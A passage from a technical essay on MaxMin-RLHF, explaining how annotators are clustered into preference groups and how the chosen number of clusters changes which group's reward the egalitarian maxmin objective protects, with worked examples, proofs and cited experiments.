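# Choosing the number of annotator clusters and its effect on egalitarian reward objectives

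## How annotators are clustered and how the worst-off cluster guides training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their output. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual version fits a single reward model to all annotators' choices.

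Annotators disagree, however, and a single reward model tends to fit the preferences of the larger group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting annotators into clusters with similar preferences, fitting a reward model for each cluster, and training the system to do as well as possible for whichever cluster fares worst. Whoever runs the method has to choose the number of clusters, $K$, beforehand. This choice determines who can be "the worst-off", which ranges from the whole population when there is one cluster to a single person when each annotator has their own.

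### From one choice to a trained policy

Let annotator $i$ compare two responses, $y$ and $y'$, to a prompt $x$. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that she has a reward function $r_i$ that she never reports, and that her choice depends on it only through a difference:

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. If the reward for $y$ is higher by 1, she picks it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding the same constant to all her rewards changes none of these probabilities, so her choices can reveal only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This doesn't matter with one annotator, but it complicates deciding which of two people is worse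 off.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the function under which the recorded choices were most probable. Write $y_j^{+}$ for the response that won comparison $j$ and $y_j^{-}$ for the one that lost. The fitted model is

$$\hat R = \arg\max_R \sum_j \log \sigma\big(R(x_j,y_j^{+}) - R(x_j,y_j^{-})\big).$$

They usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to raise this sum. If they train only the new layer, this becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

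The last step trains the policy, which is the language model regarded as a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt a distribution over responses. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the same language model before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without it, the policy could learn to produce poor responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy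 in small steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the choices, computing the reward from the ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the reference.

### Why one reward model favours the majority

Now let the comparisons come from several groups, where group $g$ supplies a share $w_g$ of the data and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $p_g$. A model that cannot see who made which choice has only the overall frequencies to go on. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the likelihood is highest when the fitted probability equals

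$$p = \sum_g w_g\, p_g,$$

provided the model is flexible enough to reach it. Each group thus pulls on the result in proportion to its share.

This is an average of choice probabilities, which can differ greatly from an average of rewards. Suppose three quarters of annotators mildly prefer response A to response B and choose it 70% of the time, while the remaining quarter strongly dislike A and choose it 1% of the time. The pooled frequency is $0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.5275$, so the single reward model scores A higher by 0.11. The reward differences behind these choices are $+0.85$ for the larger group and $-4.60$ for the smaller. Their weighted average is $-0.51$, so B has the higher average reward. Choice probabilities cannot fall below zero, so a strong dislike lowers the pooled frequency hardly more than a moderate one. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion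 in general terms, with the standard approach giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, and DPO applied to such data follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. It is therefore only roughly right to say that ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward over everyone.

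Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the damage to a particular group. With rewards that are linear in a set of features, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and group $g$'s own is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_g)}{4D},$$

where $D$ bounds the size of the features and $\epsilon$ measures how much further the group's preferences lie from some other group's than anyone else's do. The bound grows as the group shrinks, but not by much: between a share of one half and a share near zero it only doubles. It gives the direction of the effect and says little about its size.

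An early experiment in the same paper shows the size of the effect. The researchers simulated two groups, one that wanted answers an elementary school pupil could follow and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field would understand. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences and tested how often it predicted each group's choices. With equal numbers, it was right 66.8% of the time for the first group and 70.4% for the second. When the first group was the majority, accuracy for the second fell below chance, to 48.8% at a ratio of 2:1, 45.2% at 6:1 and 42% at 10:1. Accuracy for the majority stayed between 71% and 73% at all three ratios.

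Overall accuracy in that experiment also fell, from 68.6% to 56.8%, but only because it counts the two groups equally. If the groups are weighted 10:1, as in the training data, the 56.8% becomes 68.9%. A developer who tested the reward model on a new sample from the same annotators would not have noticed the problem.

### The mixture model

A natural response is to allow more than one reward function. A mixture model supposes that each of the $n$ annotators belongs to one of $K$ types. Nobody observes the types. Type $k$ has a population share $w_k$, with the shares adding up to one, and a reward function $R_k$ that all its members have in common. If annotator $i$ made $m_i$ comparisons, the probability of her choices, supposing she is of type $k$, is

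$$L_{ik} = \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} \sigma\big(R_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{+}) - R_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{-})\big),$$

and without knowledge of her type it is $\sum_k w_k L_{ik}$. The product runs over all of one person's choices, so the data must record who chose what.

Fitting a reward function to each type of annotator requires knowing who belongs to that type, but working out which type each annotator most resembles requires knowing the reward functions. Expectation-maximization (EM), an old statistical algorithm for such circular problems, starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The E-step ("expectation") uses the current reward functions to assign annotators to types, and the M-step ("maximization") uses those assignments to refit the reward functions.

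MaxMin-RLHF uses hard assignment, in which every annotator goes wholly to one cluster:

1. E-step: put annotator $i$ in the cluster whose reward model makes her choices most probable, $c(i) = \arg\max_k L_{ik}$.
2. M-step: refit each $R_k$ by maximum likelihood on the choices of the annotators now in cluster $k$.
3. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

Soft assignment keeps the doubt about where a person belongs. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, compute for each annotator a posterior weight, the probability that she belongs to type $k$ given her choices:

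$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} w_l L_{il}}.$$

Their M-step then updates the shares and the reward functions together. The new share of type $k$ is the average weight, $w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$, and the new reward function maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma\big(R_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{+}) - R_k(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{-})\big),$$

so that a person who is 75% of type 1 counts three quarters towards $R_1$ and one quarter towards $R_2$. (Their algorithm builds on DPO, so each type gets its own policy and the reward is implicit in it. The weights work the same way.)

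Hard and soft assignment can favor different clusters for the same annotator. Suppose an annotator's choices have probability 0.03 under cluster 1, which holds 80% of the population, and 0.04 under cluster 2, which holds 20%. Hard assignment puts her in cluster 2 because it fits her choices better, but soft assignment gives cluster 1 a posterior weight of $0.024/(0.024+0.008) = 0.75$ because it also accounts for cluster size. Such cases arise mainly when annotators have made few comparisons. With dozens of choices each, one $L_{ik}$ is usually much larger than the others, so the weights are nearly 0 or 1 and the choice between hard and soft assignment hardly matters. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that soft assignment has better theoretical guarantees. Neither version is sure to find the best overall clustering, since the result can depend on the starting guess, and neither has a step for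 adding clusters.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write down the quantity that hard assignment tries to maximise:

$$\max_{R_1,\dots,R_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k} \log L_{ik}.$$

The clustering objective counts each annotator's fit under whichever reward function suits her best. Before clustering, Park and colleagues learn a representation of the responses from all annotators' data. Each cluster's reward function is then a short vector of weights on that representation, which takes far fewer comparisons to estimate. Their practical algorithm starts each cluster from one randomly chosen annotator. In every round, it draws $K$ annotators at random, moves each to the cluster that fits her best, and updates the clusters on those annotators' data.

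Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Park and colleagues trains a separate policy for each cluster, and each annotator gets her own cluster's policy. Their bound on the shortfall summed over annotators contains one term that grows with $K$, because each reward function is trained on less data, and another that shrinks with $K$, because the members of a cluster resemble each other more. This is a reason to avoid a very small or very large $K$ when each annotator gets her own cluster's policy. But the bound is on a sum over annotators, so it does not carry over to a method that maximizes only the minimum.

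### Training for the worst-off cluster

MaxMin-RLHF produces one policy for everybody, and some notation is useful for saying what that policy aims at. Let

$$u_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

be the reward of annotator $i$ under policy $\pi$. Let $C_1,\dots,C_K$ be the clusters, so that every annotator is in exactly one. The share of cluster $k$ is $w_k = |C_k|/n$, and its cluster mean is

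$$\bar u_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k} u_i(\pi).$$

The maxmin objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \Big[\min_{k=1,\dots,K} \bar u_k(\pi)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. As they state it, the rule is that society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals. Their objective replaces individuals with groups, which is why the number of clusters matters.

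Since $\bar u_k$ is not observed directly, the algorithm uses the policy's average score under the fitted model $R_k$ instead. If the members of a cluster share one reward function, as the mixture model assumes, the two values agree up to estimation error and the arbitrary zero point. Otherwise, $R_k$ is itself a pooled model and has the distortion described above on a smaller scale.

The training loop is short. Once EM has produced the reward models, each round goes as follows:

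1. Sample responses from the current policy and compute its average score under each of the $K$ reward models.
2. Find the cluster with the lowest average.
3. Make a PPO update that raises the reward of that cluster, with the usual penalty for drift.
4. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

If two clusters have rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, the updates optimize only the first cluster's reward until it reaches the second's or can't increase any further. If it passes the second's, the updates switch to the second cluster, which now has the lowest reward. With small enough steps, the policy should settle where the lowest reward can't increase any further, or where two or more clusters tie for lowest and raising one's reward would lower another's.

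This objective does not include the shares $w_k$, so a cluster with 2% of the annotators determines the whole update for as long as its mean is the lowest. This is meant to protect minorities, but it also makes the way the clusters were drawn very important. Chidambaram and colleagues instead keep a weight on every cluster and gradually shift weight towards clusters with high regret, meaning those that fall furthest short of what they would get under the policy best for them.

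### What the experiments tested

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated preference data favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while the maxmin policy's reviews were both positive and short. These two preferences are easy to reconcile, so the test shows that the method can find a good compromise where one exists.

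The larger experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The researchers built three datasets, each from two groups given opposite instructions: simple versus expert-level answers, concise versus very informative ones, and friendly versus unfriendly ones. Every group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. EM, run with two clusters on the 60 training users, had placed every user correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged the resulting policies on 50 prompts from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won against the original Tulu2-7B. Rows with a ratio show results for a single reward model trained on the two groups mixed in that proportion, where the second group in each pair is the minority.

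| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, two clusters | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single model, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single model, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

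In all three datasets, the second group does better under maxmin than under any single model, and the first group loses little or nothing. But with 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so no single gap in the table is strong evidence. The comparison with the 10:1 row also somewhat overstates maxmin's advantage, because the clusters came from an even mix. Compared with the 1:1 row, which matches that mix, the second group gains 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points.

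In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested MaxMin-RLHF, which they call the de facto framework for fairness between groups, with training data that included few examples from the minority. In their film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both short and positive. The minority's average score under maxmin training was 0.673 when the minority supplied 20% of the data and 0.590 when it supplied 1%, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true rewards. Their analysis takes the groups as known, so errors in sorting annotators cannot explain the gap. The minority scored lower because the policy was trained on a poor estimate of its preferences, even though the objective gave it full priority.

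None of these experiments shows how to choose $K$. Chakraborty and colleagues set it to 2 because they had built each dataset from two groups, and the users who were sorted perfectly after four rounds were following opposite instructions. Real annotators don't come with such labels. Park and colleagues used real annotators, the five most prolific contributors to a dataset of summary comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons each. Clustered reward models predicted their choices better than a single model did, and with the larger of two language models, LLaMA3 8B, the difference was statistically significant when part of the language model was trained along with the reward layer. But they also used two clusters and reported no other value. Chidambaram and colleagues leave $K$ as a setting to be tuned. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that all such methods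 rely on stable, coherent groups, which real users may not form. It adds that very small clusters contain too little data, while large ones can hide real differences among their members.

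## What the number of clusters does to the maxmin objective

The maxmin objective has the same formula for every $K$, but its meaning changes with $K$. If $K=1$, everyone is in one cluster and the minimum runs over a single number. Leaving the drift penalty aside, the objective is then the average reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\pi).$$

This is the utilitarian goal. If $K=n$, every annotator has a cluster of her own, each cluster mean is one person's reward, and the objective becomes

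$$\max_\pi \; \min_{i} \, u_i(\pi).$$

This is the egalitarian rule as Chakraborty and colleagues quote it, with individuals in place of groups. Suppose for now that the developer knows every $u_i$ and that all the $u_i$ share one scale.

### Ten annotators and three policies

An invented example shows what happens between the two extremes. Six annotators are of type a, three are of type b and one is of type c, and annotators of the same type have identical rewards. A developer must pick one of three policies, with no drift penalty. The last three columns give the lowest cluster mean for one, two and three clusters.

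| Policy | Type a (6) | Type b (3) | Type c (1) | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.67** | 0.325 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.59 | **0.575** | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

The annotators' preferences are the same in all three columns. With one cluster, the developer picks policy A, whose average is 0.67. With two clusters, types b and c share a cluster, whose mean is $(3\times0.4+0.1)/4=0.325$ under policy A and $(3\times0.7+0.2)/4=0.575$ under policy B, so the developer picks B. With three clusters, the type-c annotator has her own cluster, and the developer picks policy C because it gives her 0.5.

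Moving from policy A to policy C raises the type-c annotator's reward by 0.4 and each type-b annotator's by 0.1. It also lowers the reward of each of the six type-a annotators by 0.4, a loss that the objective doesn't include.

Types b and c share a cluster because their reward differences are the most similar. Clustering compares annotators on these differences because choices reveal nothing else about rewards. If each policy stands for a single response, the squared gaps between two types' reward differences, summed over the three pairs of responses, are 0.38 for b and c, 0.62 for a and b, and 0.96 for a and c. If the clustering had joined a and b instead, the developer would have picked policy C with only two clusters. The outcome therefore depends on which types share a cluster as well as on the number of clusters.

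### Splitting a cluster cannot raise the lowest mean

In every row of the table, the lowest cluster mean falls or stays the same as $K$ grows. This holds whenever the new clusters come only from splitting old ones, so that the new partition refines the old.

Take a cluster $S$ and split it into parts $S_1,\dots,S_m$. Its mean is the average of the parts' means, weighted by their sizes, and an average is never below its smallest term:

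$$\bar u_S(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S_j|}{|S|}\,\bar u_{S_j}(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_j \bar u_{S_j}(\pi).$$

Let $\mathcal P$ be the coarse partition and $\mathcal P'$ a refinement of it. Applying the inequality to each cluster of $\mathcal P$ gives, for every policy,

$$\min_{S'\in\mathcal P'} \bar u_{S'}(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{S\in\mathcal P} \bar u_S(\pi).$$

The best achievable value is also no higher for the fine partition than for the coarse one. If $\pi'$ is the best policy for the fine partition, its value there is no higher than its value on the coarse partition, which is no higher than the best value on the coarse partition. This still holds after subtracting the drift penalty, because the penalty depends only on the policy.

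Every partition refines the single cluster, and the partition into individuals refines every other one. For any clustering at all, then,

$$\min_i u_i(\pi) \;\le\; \min_k \bar u_k(\pi) \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_i u_i(\pi).$$

How far the minimum falls depends on which annotators the split separates. If a cluster splits in two, the worse-off part has a share $s$ of its members, and the parts' means differ by $g$, then the worse-off part's mean is $(1-s)\,g$ below the old cluster mean. Under policy B, the cluster of types b and c has a mean of 0.575. The type-c annotator is a quarter of that cluster and the gap between the types is 0.5, so her mean is $0.575 - 0.75\times0.5 = 0.2$. For a given gap, separating a few worse-off people lowers the minimum more than halving a large cluster does, but the mean of such a small cluster is harder to estimate.

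### Limits of the result

Splitting a cluster lowers a policy's value only if one of the new parts has a mean below the previous lowest mean. Dividing the six type-a annotators into two groups of three creates two clusters with the same mean, so the minimum doesn't change. The same is true of every further split of the three types in the example, so $K=10$ gives the same answer as $K=3$.

A more serious limit is that the result concerns the value of the objective and does not directly concern the worst-off person's reward under the winning policy. In the example, that reward rises with $K$, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.5, but it can also fall. Take four annotators in two clusters of two. Policy P gives 0.4 to each member of the first cluster and 1.0 to each member of the second. Policy Q gives 1.0 and 0.1 to the two members of the first cluster, and 0.55 to each member of the second. With one cluster,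 P wins by 0.7 to 0.55. With two clusters, Q wins by 0.55 to 0.4, and the lowest individual reward drops from 0.4 to 0.1. This happens because the objective uses only cluster means, and the 1.0 in the first cluster offsets the 0.1. The lowest individual reward is sure to be as high as any available policy can make it only when $K=n$.

The result also requires nested clusters, which the usual methods don't guarantee. Park and colleagues fit all $K$ reward functions jointly for a given $K$, so a run with three clusters is independent of an earlier run with two. Even the best-fitting clusters may not be nested. If six annotators are evenly spaced along a line, the tightest two clusters are the first three people and the last three, while the tightest three clusters are consecutive pairs, and the middle pair contains one person from each of the two larger clusters.

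If the clusters are not nested, the maxmin value can rise with $K$. Suppose the type-c annotator has made so few comparisons that her cluster depends on the algorithm's starting guess. A run with two clusters isolates her and puts types a and b together. The best policy is then C, with a value of 0.5. A run with three clusters puts her with the six type-a annotators and splits type b in two. The best policy is now B, with a value of $(6\times0.6+0.2)/7\approx0.543$. The objective has risen even though her reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. For the refinement result to apply, a developer has to build the clusters hierarchically, splitting existing ones at each step.

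Adding new groups differs from splitting old ones, but it can't raise the minimum either. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which several AI providers, each with its own goals, compete for users. No one in this market trains a single policy for the worst-off group. The paper's guarantee for a group depends on how much weight at least one provider's utility places on that group's interests, and on how closely a weighted sum of the groups' utilities matches the provider's. The experiments varied the number of groups from two to five using OpinionQA, a dataset of how demographic groups and language models answer survey questions. As the number of groups grew, the match improved, but the weight on the worst-covered group worsened faster, so the guarantee weakened overall. This is partly because the paper defines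 a provider's utility as an average over the groups, so the weight on any one group shrinks as groups are added. The finding agrees in direction with the refinement result, but it is weak evidence about maxmin training.

### Maxmin as a weighted average

The lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average that one can form from them, since the way to make the average as low as possible is to put all the weight on the smallest. Writing $\Delta_K$ for the set of non-negative weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ that add up to one,

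$$\max_\pi \min_k \bar u_k(\pi) = \max_\pi \min_{\lambda\in\Delta_K} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\bar u_k(\pi).$$

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) moves the minimum over the weights $\lambda$ outside the maximum over policies. Sion's minimax theorem allows this because the objective, with the drift penalty included, is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. There are therefore fixed weights $\lambda^*$ for which ordinary training on the weighted average reward yields the maxmin policy. These are the least favourable weights, those under which the best achievable average is lowest.

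Wang and colleagues also give the policy in closed form. If $\pi_k$ is the policy trained on reward $k$ alone, the maxmin policy for suitably normalised rewards is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k^*},$$

so a developer who already has the separate policies needs to find only the weights. Their rewards stand for qualities of a response and not for clusters of annotators, but the mathematics is the same. In a film-review task with two qualities, the weights settled at 0.386 on positive sentiment and 0.614 on brevity. In a second task, an assistant had to be helpful, harmless and humorous. With the weaker of two drift penalties, the weight on humour went almost to zero. Even so, the resulting policy beat the reference model on humour in 54.1% of decided comparisons, against 46.3% on helpfulness, its lowest score. Wang and colleagues explain that the policy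 trained for harmlessness already scored well on humour. A reward that isn't among the lowest at the solution needs no weight.

When the clusters are groups of people, the weight $\lambda_k$ on cluster $k$ is split equally among its members, so each has a weight of $\lambda_k/|C_k|$. If one cluster has all the weight, each member's weight reaches its maximum of $1/|C_k|$, which is $1/w_k$ times the equal share of $1/n$. In the example, everyone has the equal share when $K=1$. When $K=2$, the three type-b annotators and the type-c annotator each have 2.5 times the equal share, and the six type-a annotators have zero weight. When $K=3$, the type-c annotator has ten times the equal share, and everyone else has zero weight.

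This gives a second proof of the refinement result. Any personal weights that are constant within the coarse clusters are also constant within the fine ones, so splitting clusters keeps all the old weightings and adds more extreme ones. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher. A developer could also cap each person's weight directly, without clusters. The minimum is then the lower-tail mean, which is the average reward of the worst-off fraction of annotators.

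Group distributionally robust optimization in machine learning is the same problem. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) defines it as finding the decision that minimizes the largest group-average loss for a given partition of the data. Replacing loss with negative reward gives maxmin over cluster means. Because the partition is given, the definition doesn't specify how many groups there should be.

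When the weights depend on who is worst off, adding a constant to one annotator's rewards can change which policy is chosen, which cannot happen with fixed weights. Adding 0.4 to all of the type-c annotator's rewards changes none of her choice probabilities. It raises the average reward of every policy by 0.04, so with $K=1$ the developer still picks policy A. With $K=3$, however, the lowest rewards become 0.4 under policy A, 0.6 under B and 0.5 under C, and the choice moves from C to B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves a general version. If a rule for combining rewards has to rank responses the same way under every set of rewards consistent with people's choices, then, under weak regularity conditions, it must be a fixed weighted sum plus a constant. Maxmin over two or more clusters does not have this form, though the mean does. Anyone who sets $K$ above one therefore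 needs an assumption about each cluster's zero point, which choice data cannot provide.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Maxmin is the extreme member of a family. For positive rewards, the power mean of the cluster means, with each cluster weighted by its size, is

$$M_p(\pi) = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \bar u_k(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p\le 1.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary mean. As $p$ falls, low cluster means pull the result down more strongly, and as $p\to-\infty$ it approaches the minimum. (At $p=0$ the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

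The refinement result extends to the whole family through Jensen's inequality, by which a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. For $p$ between 0 and 1, $x^p$ is concave, so splitting a cluster $S$ gives

$$\bar u_S^{\,p} \;\ge\; \sum_j \frac{|S_j|}{|S|}\,\bar u_{S_j}^{\,p}.$$

Multiplying the inequality by $w_S$, summing over clusters and taking the power $1/p$ shows that $M_p$ cannot increase. For negative $p$ the function is convex and the inequality reverses, but taking the power $1/p$ reverses it again. The result for the geometric mean follows from the concavity of the logarithm. When $p=1$, equality holds throughout, so the number of clusters has no effect.

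Here are the winning policy and its value in the example for several values of $p$:

| $p$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ (mean) | A, 0.670 | A, 0.670 | A, 0.670 |
| $0$ (geometric mean) | A, 0.670 | A, 0.599 | A, 0.566 |
| $-1$ (harmonic mean) | A, 0.670 | B, 0.590 | B, 0.519 |
| $-2$ | A, 0.670 | B, 0.590 | C, 0.500 |
| $-\infty$ (minimum) | A, 0.670 | B, 0.575 | C, 0.500 |

With one cluster, $p$ makes no difference, because there can be no inequality between clusters. A developer who chooses a strongly egalitarian $p$ and a small $K$ may therefore get much the same policy as a utilitarian. With a moderate $p$, choosing the wrong $K$ does less harm. At $p=0$, the example yields policy A for every $K$, though at $K=3$ policy A beats policy B by only 0.566 to 0.563.

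All this assumes that clusters count in proportion to their size. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses a related family for $M$ parties and gives each party the same weight, $1/M$. If the parties are clusters of unequal size, the number of clusters matters even for the plain average. With three equally weighted clusters, policy A scores $(0.9+0.4+0.1)/3\approx0.467$, while B and C tie at 0.5. If type a is split into two identical halves, policy A's score rises to $(0.9+0.9+0.4+0.1)/4=0.575$ and it wins, ahead of B at 0.525. The split separated no one who disagreed, but it raised type a's share of the total weight from one third to one half. Equal weighting thus makes the result depend on how finely the clustering divides each part of the population. The minimum doesn't have this particular problem, since duplicating a value never changes the lowest one.

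Power means require positive rewards, whereas fitted rewards are often negative. Park and colleagues use an exponential version that works for any sign, and they apply it to individuals with equal weight:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha = \frac1\alpha \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

The aggregate with parameter $\alpha$ tends to the mean as $\alpha\to0$ and to the minimum as $\alpha\to-\infty$. If a developer applies it to cluster means weighted by cluster size, Jensen's inequality shows that splitting the clusters further cannot raise it when $\alpha$ is negative.

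### Why one cluster is only roughly utilitarian

So far we have assumed that the developer knows everyone's reward. In practice she has to fit it, and with $K=1$ she fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, which averages their choice probabilities rather than their rewards. Suppose 60% of people have a reward difference of $+2$ between two responses and 40% have a difference of $-4$. The mean difference is $-0.4$, so a utilitarian would prefer the second response. But the pooled probability of choosing the first is $0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-4)\approx0.536$, so the pooled model ranks the first response higher.

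*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* traces the discrepancy to the curvature of the logistic function. With $\bar\Delta$ for the mean reward difference and $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$ for its variance across people, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to $\bar\Delta$, so disagreement pushes the pooled probability towards one half and sometimes past it. In the example, the variance is 8.64 and the approximation gives 0.606, which overshoots but is on the correct side of one half. The paper proposes adding the variance term to DPO. Estimating the variance requires pairs of choices from the same person, which anonymous data lack.

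The problem arises only when annotators disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates a result, already present in Zermelo's work, that the Borda count and the reward function rank responses identically if a single Bradley–Terry model generated all the choices. When annotators disagree, the Borda count tends to favour responses that few people mind. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, yet medium wins under the Borda count.

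The same paper finds such reversals in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and the researchers estimated rewards for the possible answers in three groups defined by political leaning. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A modest change in which alternatives the answers were compared with changed the Borda winner, whereas the average reward doesn't depend on the alternatives.

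In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled reward model as the utility of a "mythical" user. They measure a method's loss by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter $s$ sets how sharply choices respond to them. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about $s/2$ when $s$ is large. Without a limit on drift, the worst-case ratio for RLHF is at least about $s$ and at most of order $s^2$. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in $s$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average, stays at about $s/2$ with or without the limit, so RLHF can lose considerably more than is unavoidable with so little data per person. These are worst cases, and typical populations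 may do much better.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares the solution of anonymous RLHF with the weighting of training data sources that maximizes total welfare. The comparison looks at how total welfare changes when one source gets slightly more weight. At the anonymous RLHF solution, these changes average to zero across sources, whereas at the best weighting each change would have to be zero.

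The gap matters for larger $K$ too, because each cluster's reward model pools its members. The refinement result holds for true cluster means but can fail for fitted ones. Suppose two groups of equal size respond to two prompts, and we measure the policy's response to each prompt against a fixed baseline response. The first group has a reward difference of $+6$ on one prompt and $-2$ on the other, and the second group has the reverse, so both groups average $+2$. A single model fitted to both groups predicts a choice probability of $(\sigma(6)+\sigma(-2))/2\approx0.558$ on each prompt, which corresponds to a reward difference of only $+0.23$. Splitting the cluster into the two groups raises the fitted minimum from 0.23 to 2, although the true minimum was already 2. If the lowest fitted mean rises as a developer adds clusters, the pooling error may have shrunk without the policy treating anyone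 better.

In maxmin training, the number of clusters thus determines both how finely the developer measures people's rewards and whose average counts as the worst case. A utilitarian has reason to separate these effects, because she needs several clusters to compute the average correctly but wants to combine them with a mean weighted by group size, not the minimum. In the 60–40 example, a developer who fits the two groups separately and then averages the fitted differences this way recovers the correct $-0.4$.

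## Whose worst case counts, and how rewards are compared between clusters

For any $K$ below $n$, the maxmin objective protects the average member of some group rather than an individual. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether to prioritize the worst-off groups or the worst-off individuals, and arguments on both sides apply to clusters of annotators.

### The case for groups

The best-known principle of this kind is the difference principle, which the philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. *Who are the least advantaged?* (Tungodden and Vallentyne, 2006) shows that Rawls meant a group, though many readers take him to mean the single worst-off person. He suggested counting everyone with no more than the average income and wealth of unskilled workers, or everyone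 with less than half the median.

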